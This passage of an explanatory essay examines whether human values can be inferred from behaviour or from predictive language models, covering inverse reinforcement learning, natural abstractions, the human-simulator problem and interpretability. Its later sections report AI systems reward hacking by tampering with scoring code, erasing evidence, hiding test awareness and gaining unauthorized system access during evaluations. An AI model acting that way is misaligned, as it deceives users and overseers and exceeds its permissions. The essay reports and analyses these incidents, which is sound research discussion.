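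Both results assume we know what kind of planner the person is. Without that assumption, observing the person in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity. If one set of wants and way of planning fits the person's behavior, then the opposite wants combined with the opposite way of planning fit it equally well in every environment.

People can also say what they want. If the woman explains that she forgot the café closes on Mondays, most listeners will conclude that she wanted coffee and made a mistake. But such statements are less reliable evidence of deeper values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that how people assess their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Speech is also a kind of behavior, so a woman with reversed wants and reversed planning would give the same explanation. Believing her means assuming that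 people usually know what they want and say so honestly, which is reasonable for coffee but less so for matters on which people deceive themselves.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that hand, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The rewards are exactly opposite in the two cases, but Alice makes the same call.

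If Alice were a program, a reader who knew what the variables in her code stood for could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, which would distinguish the motives. Probing a forecaster would show how the forecaster processes information rather than how Alice does.

### Good forecasts from a wrong model

In practice, researchers choose a planner and estimate the reward that best explains the data. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how this can go wrong when the model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions don't match how the person decides. They discuss models that are wrong about what the person knows, what she can do, or how far ahead she is planning.

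One of their examples is a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes she knew it was closed may infer that she wanted a walk. If the model also wrongly assumes she had the fare for a bus, it may infer that she dislikes buses.

Their example about planning shows why high accuracy doesn't rule out these errors. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it wrongly predicts two days off, its accuracy is 98 percent, and anyone choosing by accuracy would prefer the model with the wrong values.

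Scoring by log loss doesn't necessarily favor the model with the right goal. Suppose the first model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day. Its average loss is 0.056, even after a large penalty on the last day. The model with the right goal scores worse, with an average loss of 0.062, if it gives the correct action a probability of 0.94 each day. The first model's error becomes obvious if a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, because it predicts that the person will continue with the boring work, while the model with the right goal predicts that they will take the shortcut.

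One objection is that real behavior contains more clues about people's goals. A student working toward an exam studies differently from one who reads for fun, so a model that accounts for the exam should predict more of the details. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but not decisive. They point out that linguists had good reason to expect explicit models of grammar to help predict the next word, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence did better.

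Steinhardt and Evans also simulated how a wrong assumption affects inferences about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last one. After she had waited six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality gave a very high probability that the paper mattered less to her than the effort of writing it. A model that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give immediate costs extra weight, never gave this a high probability. Once she wrote the paper, the first model treated the whole episode as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to about where it had started.

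More accurate psychology would fix that error, but their last example is harder. Bob smokes and would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behavior well, including how he would act in many situations that never arise. People who know about addiction may still doubt that he values it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting people's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. They add that choices people make after careful reflection may be a better guide to their values than everyday choices. Forecasting those choices would be more useful, but someone would first have to decide what counts as careful reflection.

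### Doing better than the person

These errors matter most for a system meant to improve on people's decisions. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining problem is to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the "easy" version because prediction is already solved, but he considers it wide open.

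A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine act exactly as the person would, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of which actions are mistakes. Christiano argues that this model of error is the central part of the problem, since it determines which parts of human behavior the machine should keep.

Suppose a woman always takes a long route to a café. A forecaster needs to know only that she does this, but a navigation assistant also needs to know whether she likes the view or has never noticed the shorter path. Training for accuracy does not favor either explanation, because both predict the same walk.

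The assistant could tell her about the shorter path and see what she does. That would work because she is probably a good judge of walks and one bad walk does little harm. Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving somewhere. He is concerned about tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where nobody can easily check whether a recommendation is better than what people would have chosen, and people may not agree on what an error-free person would do.

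He also expected ordinary progress in AI to make human behavior fairly predictable without solving this problem. Centaur's accuracy in psychology experiments fits that expectation, because its training never required it to classify any choice as a mistake.

### How wrong the inferred reward can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove there is no guarantee that a slightly wrong model of choice will lead to only slightly wrong values. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the functions are opposites.

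A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm on this scale, because it only rescales the reward. But an error in the discount rate $\gamma$, however small, can put the inferred reward half the maximum distance from the true one. An error in the model of what people's actions lead to can do the same. Errors in $\gamma$ are hard to avoid, because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

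Potential shaping explains the problem with $\gamma$. Suppose the observer assumes that $\gamma$ is 0.99 when it is really 0.98. The observer can add any term of the form $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the inferred reward without making the fit worse. For a person whose $\gamma$ is 0.98, only part of that term is harmless:

$$0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\,0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

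If $\Phi$ is 1,000 at the bookshop and zero everywhere else, the last term is a false bonus of 10 points for each step that ends at the bookshop. Increasing $\Phi$ there can make the bonus arbitrarily large.

Small errors in the record of what people do can be even more misleading. If $\beta$ is 1, the woman chooses the café 50.25 percent of the time when it is worth 0.01 more to her than the bookshop, and 49.75 percent of the time when it is worth 0.01 less. These preferences are opposites, but telling them apart would take very many observations. Skalse and Abate prove that every model of choice in which behavior varies smoothly with reward, including Boltzmann rationality, has this weakness.

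These are worst cases. An algorithm that favors small rewards would not normally add 1,000 points to the bookshop, and confusing two preferences of 0.01 would normally do the woman almost no harm. But the harm could be larger than it looks, because a gap of 0.01 with a $\beta$ of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 10 with a $\beta$ of 0.001, so someone who seems indifferent may care a great deal and be very bad at choosing.

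The errors in the inferred reward also seem to shrink as models of choice improve. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors and more accurate models led to smaller ones.

### Rewards computed from a language model

Two papers from 2025 nevertheless show how to compute a reward from a model that has only learned to predict text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from the model's *logits*, the scores it gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They treat these scores as action values $\hat{Q}$ and obtain

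$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \alpha \log \hat{\pi}(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\big(\hat{Q}(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $s'$ is the text with that token added, and $\hat{\pi}$ gives the model's probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. They prove this is a reward function that a form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the training text.

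The two $V$ terms are potential shaping. Over a whole reply they cancel, except for the first:

$$\hat{r}(\text{reply}) = \alpha \log \hat{\pi}(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

Every reply to the same prompt has the same $V(\text{prompt})$, so the reward ranks replies by their probability under the model. In the café example, 80 of the 100 walkers went in. With $\alpha$ at 1 and the $V$ terms left out, the formula gives going in a reward of $\log 0.8$, or −0.22, and walking past a reward of $\log 0.2$, or −1.61. These rewards contain the same information as the frequencies, and they would be the same if all 80 people had gone in out of a habit they wanted to break.

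This reward also closely resembles one of the wrong answers in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the reward function that gives a person 1 point for whatever she does. Log-probability is a graded version of that function, and someone who chose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\hat{r}}$, without planning ahead, would reproduce the policy exactly. The formula therefore restates the policy as a reward. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even full knowledge of an expert's policy wouldn't be enough to approximate the expert's true reward. Their guarantees instead concern comparisons between replies, and assume that the experts who wrote the training text were already choosing in a noisily optimal way.

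The computed reward is still useful. Li, Xu and colleagues used it to pick the better of two replies on the RM-Bench benchmark. It was right 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four models trained to judge replies. But the reward came from a model already trained to follow instructions, and that training probably made good replies more likely. They also used the reward to train a mathematics model further, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent.

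These results show that probability is often a good guide to quality, especially when the training text contains many good answers, but not that the model has one set of values. The reply that suited academics got the higher reward 77 percent of the time when the prompt described academic preferences, but only 30 percent of the time when the prompt was about entertainment. One would expect this difference from a forecast of what different kinds of people would write or prefer.

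Raw probability also favors brevity, which few people value, because each token adds a negative number to the total and shorter replies therefore tend to score higher. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability assigned by a copy of the model saved halfway through its training on example replies. The difference measures what the second half of that training made more likely. In a problem about overtime pay, the corrected score was low at the digit where the researchers had inserted a mistake. The correction works because the researchers chose the examples and decided that length shouldn't count, so some of the judgment about what is good came from them.

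The same formula gives a high reward to mistakes that are common enough in the training text. If most writers on a subject repeat a misconception, it will score higher than the correction. Li, Xu and colleagues recognize that training on such a reward could amplify a model's biases, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or a rule-based checker. Unlike the model's probabilities alone, that feedback could mark a common answer as wrong.

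## Whether a predictor's knowledge of values can be used for alignment

People can mark a common answer as wrong, but they can check only a small share of what an AI system does. Their feedback would improve much more of the system's behavior if the system already had a concept of what people value and the feedback only had to point to it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this could happen without anyone planning it. He gave the whole process only about a 10 percent chance of working, but his argument separates the steps from prediction to alignment so that each can be examined on its own.

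### From molecules to values

Wentworth starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. Like the physics of Dennett's Martians, the model could predict everything the people do and would contain their values without identifying them. To use it to aim an AI system at those values, someone would need to know which arrangements of molecules amount to valuing something. Wentworth calls this correspondence the *embedding*. He concludes that any good enough predictor of people contains their values somewhere, and that the hard part is identifying them.

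The same is true of trees, since a molecule-level model of a forest contains trees without marking where they are. Yet real neural networks often have a simple internal representation of trees, such as the activity of one neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that a network can't track every molecule, so it keeps summaries that help it predict things elsewhere. The exact position of a molecule in a tree makes no detectable difference to someone a hundred meters away, because the random motion of the air drowns it out. The tree's height does make a difference. A *natural abstraction* is a summary $f(X)$ of a thing $X$ that keeps whatever matters far away:

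$$P(\text{far away} \mid X) \approx P(\text{far away} \mid f(X))$$

The summary should also stay much the same whatever distance counts as "far". If so, networks with different designs and training data should learn similar summaries.

Values are a plausible candidate. Whether the woman keeps her promises affects where she will be next week, what she will say on the phone and whether her friend relies on her, while how she places her feet on the way to the café affects none of these. Wentworth compares values to a tree's branching pattern, which is a property of the tree and part of any good summary of it. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

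In the next step, developers train the system further on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for values, because they also reflect the collection process. But if the network already has a simple concept of values, using that concept may be an easier way to do well in training than modeling how the data were collected. Wentworth gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance, assuming that the concept exists. Multiplying that by his estimate of the chance that it exists gives 7 to 14 percent, hence his overall figure of about 10 percent. He halved this figure for the long run, because an aligned AI would have to design aligned successors, and nobody would have a sure way to tell whether the AI was aligned.

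Wentworth has since narrowed the first claim. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He says his 70 percent estimate was for that claim, and he later raised it to at least 85 percent. He is agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ between cultures far more than ideas of trees do. This weakens the argument considerably, because a network could have clear concepts of promises, friends and coffee without any simple representation of how much each matters to the woman, or which she would put first after thinking it over.

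The usefulness of values for predicting people may be enough for a network to learn them, even if nothing else would lead it to. Aliens who had never met us would have no concept of the shape of a human body, but they would soon acquire one if they had to deal with us. This argument seems right, though it gives more support to the view that a network would learn concepts of the many different things that people and cultures value than to the view that it would learn a single concept of human values.

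Whether a predictor's knowledge of values can be used for alignment depends heavily on natural abstraction, the idea that different minds tend to learn the same concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mostly expects AI systems to think in concepts alien to ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction basically fails, a 99 percent chance of doom seems reasonable to him.

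### Learning the raters instead

Even if a network has a concept of values, training may not lead it to use that concept. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. People want the system to report whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on examples where they can judge the answer. The system can do well on these examples either by reporting what its own model of the vault implies or by predicting what a person looking at the camera would say. The paper calls a system that does the second a *human simulator*.

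The two give the same answers until a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe, even if the system's own model includes the theft. Adding examples in which people were fooled and answered wrongly favors the human simulator, because it predicts those answers and the honest report doesn't.

Ratings of advice have the same problem. If raters don't look up the café's opening hours, they will approve of a confident statement that it is open. A system that has learned what raters approve of therefore has no reason to check the hours first, even though someone who only wanted the woman to get her coffee would.

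Wentworth's hope was that the data would be too noisy for the system to learn how raters go wrong. A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose raters mark outcomes as good or bad, slip at random 10 percent of the time, and are systematically misled in another 5 percent of cases, for instance by a confident tone. In those cases the mark they usually give is the wrong one. A model of the raters then predicts their marks better than a model of values does, by an average of

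$$0.05 \times \left(0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right) \approx 0.088$$

in log loss per mark. Suppose also that the network already has a concept of values but would have to build its model of the raters from scratch, and that this makes values a million times more probable as an explanation at the start. The raters' better fit cancels that head start after about 160 marks. If the raters slip at random 40 percent of the time, it takes about 3,400. So noise does help, as Wentworth said, but chatbot developers collect far more ratings than that.

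The head start may not exist either. A language model has read millions of reviews, complaints and arguments about right and wrong, so it probably has concepts of what various groups of people approve of before anyone trains it on ratings. When a reader raised this objection, Wentworth agreed. He said it was why he expected the plan to fail even if natural abstractions exist, and that he had already taken it into account in his figure of 10 to 20 percent.

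More careful raters would reduce the damage. If they looked up the opening hours, a model of their approval would also favor correct hours. But such a model would still fit their ratings at least as well as a model of values does, and it would still be wrong wherever the raters are. Those errors are acceptable in advice about cafés, but much less so in decisions whose results nobody can check, and a system that knew what people value would be most useful for those decisions.

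### Did language models make values easier to specify?

Yudkowsky used a story about a wish to show how hard it is to state what we want. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, and a wish-granting machine throws her out of the building. The wish didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt, or a great many other things, and writing them all down looked hopeless.

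Matthew Barnett's 2023 *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argued that language models had changed this. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought. He agreed that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he argued that they had also expected trouble with the separate task of producing an explicit function that anyone can query to find out how good an outcome is. He quoted MIRI's Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task." By Barnett's account, people could soon ask a language model and get answers about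 as good as an average person's.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because it makes an AI's preferences unlikely to match them by chance, and because getting values into an AI's preferences is a different problem from getting them into its predictions. A MIRI document that Barnett quotes makes a similar point about evolution: people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

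Another participant pointed out that "phone a random stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Others answered that a language model can be part of the system that makes the decisions, where it has the same information and can answer without delay, while the stranger would lack the context and take far too long. This is a big practical difference, but it doesn't explain what would make the system follow the answers.

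Much of the argument was about who had predicted what, but the two sides also seem to mean different things by "values". Barnett was right that a language model can state people's values if that means what an average person would say when asked, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. There is much less evidence that a model can state what people would endorse on reflection. A model can read that the woman wishes she could give up her morning café habit and take that into account. But nobody has an answer key to score the model against on questions that people have hardly thought about, or still disagree about after much thought.

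For a very powerful AI, Yudkowsky would rather aim at properties such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction. He thinks training text contains few examples of these because people don't have those values. Someone in the same discussion replied that people do write about such ideas, so a language model could have learned them anyway. A model could learn the concepts this way, but a description of a value nobody holds gives the model little evidence of how someone who held it would behave.

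Some participants also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts values and doesn't have any. Vojta Kovarik suggested that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense. On this view, the problem was always whether powerful systems would care *robustly*, meaning that they would still care in unfamiliar situations, when other aims could interfere, and when they pursue their objective much harder. This is a better question because researchers can look for cases in which a model states the right value but acts against it.

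### Knowing and acting

There are now many cases of AI models knowing what people want and not doing it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the setup. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the models could tell users wouldn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so the cheating didn't come from misunderstanding what people wanted.

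It is less clear whether the models used this knowledge while they cheated. A model that condemns cheating when asked may not have represented the user's wishes at all while working on the task. In that case, prompting it to consider them at the right moment might be enough to prevent the cheating. Or it may have represented them and cheated anyway, because training had rewarded high scores more than compliance. METR leans toward the second explanation and describes the models as seemingly misaligned with the user's goals. Questioning a model afterward can't distinguish the two explanations, but applying a probe during the task might.

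METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for what it did to avoid detection. Breaking out of an isolated test environment counts toward the first, and lying to users or erasing evidence counts toward the second. An agent that erases evidence because users would object has predicted what they want, but uses that prediction to act against their wishes. A better model of people's values would make that agent better at hiding things, so accurate knowledge of values isn't safe in itself.

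More serious incidents followed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. It also discusses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

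Motivated reasoning can lead a model to violate a value it still holds. A model may believe that breaking into strangers' servers is wrong, but talk itself into believing that a particular stranger's server is part of the exercise and break into it. The fault is then in how it applies the value, so a perfect list of values wouldn't fix it. These incidents don't show how common such behavior is, because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards on tasks that involved attacking computers.

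Chatbots usually act on what they can tell about people's wishes, or hardly anyone would use them. Researchers can sometimes directly narrow the gap between what chatbots can tell about those wishes and what they do. Kwon did this by altering some chatbots' activity so that they respected senders' wishes more often.

### What it would take to use the knowledge

To aim an AI system at the values in a predictor, researchers would first have to find how the predictor represents them. Wentworth thought this was the main obstacle, partly because we don't know what to look for. The representation might be a score for each outcome, a set of rules, or a way of weighing one consideration against another. Choosing a probe also raises the human simulator problem again, because a probe needs labeled examples, and if the labels are people's judgments of what is good, the probe may find whatever predicts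 those judgments.

Tools that need no labels avoid this at the first stage. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Accurate reconstruction requires an informative description. The descriptions included facts about users, such as their occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

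Individual neurons can also be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add to a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable even in the largest models, and that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. If so, finding concepts will be easier than many feared. But Shone and Dunlap matched neurons to harmful text, which people can recognize at a glance, unlike what they would endorse after long reflection.

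The largest efforts to interpret neural networks now have more modest aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

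That work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved feasible, and Anthropic now uses such translations to monitor deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

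None of this rules out Wentworth's plan, which needs only one representation and not a full account of the network. But the plan uses the tools to give a system its goal, not to monitor it for signs of trouble. A monitor can be worth having if it catches half the cases, but a representation used as a goal has to be right about what is good, including in situations the system's developers never thought of.

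It is therefore important to check whether a candidate representation stands for values or for approval. Researchers could test it on cases where the two differ because a typical rater would be fooled but the researchers know the truth, such as a glowing report on a project that has failed. If the representation tracks the report, it stands for approval. If it tracks the failure, it doesn't stand for a typical rater's approval, but it could still stand for the approval of someone as well informed as the researchers. They can't rule that out this way, because they can't write cases that would fool themselves.

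A representation that passes can also stop being accurate once a system optimizes for it. Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets the highest possible score but is terrible. A system that compares ten plans will encounter such a plan in about one decision in a thousand. A system that searches a million plans per decision will find about a hundred each time and choose one, even though the representation is just as accurate over plans in general. This also limits Barnett's proposal, since people have mostly seen language models judge ordinary outcomes rather than outcomes chosen because the model rates them highly. Training a network to score well on a reading of its own activity can change the network so that the reading no longer means what it did. Taking the reading from a separate, frozen copy prevents that, but the system can still find bad plans that the copy scores highly.

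Finally, the system has to act on the representation. Developers could use it as the reward in further training, though training on a reward doesn't guarantee that a system ends up pursuing what the reward measures. They could also alter the system's activity directly while it works. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. This is encouraging, but changing the tone or content of a reply is much easier than guiding an agent through weeks of work in which every step depends on the last. Earlier experiments also found that the direction in a network's activity that best reveals a concept is usually not the one that best controls the output, so finding a representation doesn't provide a way to act on it.

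### What each kind of forecaster offers

The designers of a goal-based forecaster know where its reward function is, because they put it there, and they can give it to a planner. But the function may not represent what they think it does. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that they can't determine this from behavior without assumptions about how people choose, and in practice the function usually represents a destination or some other aim of one episode. Wentworth adds that inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a single reward function, while human values may not have that form. If his own approach worked, the system would use whatever form the network had learned.

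His plan concerns pattern-based forecasters, and what might be found in them depends on their training data. A network trained only on people's movements may have no representation of values for the plan to use. A network trained on text is much more likely to form one, but it may also learn what people claim to value and what each audience wants to hear.

A predictor might also forecast people well by using thousands of narrow regularities about what doctors, teenagers or grieving relatives tend to want, with nothing uniting them. This lack of unity would probably show only in forecasts of people whose circumstances had changed completely.

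Some designs, such as Doering's pedestrian forecaster and HumanLM, try to combine the two by training a network to represent what people want in a designated place. This makes the representation easy to find and edit, but its meaning depends on what the network learned from. Doering's simulator supplied true preferences, which nobody has for real people. HumanLM learned from another language model's judgments, so what it writes under "values" may be whatever that model rates highly.
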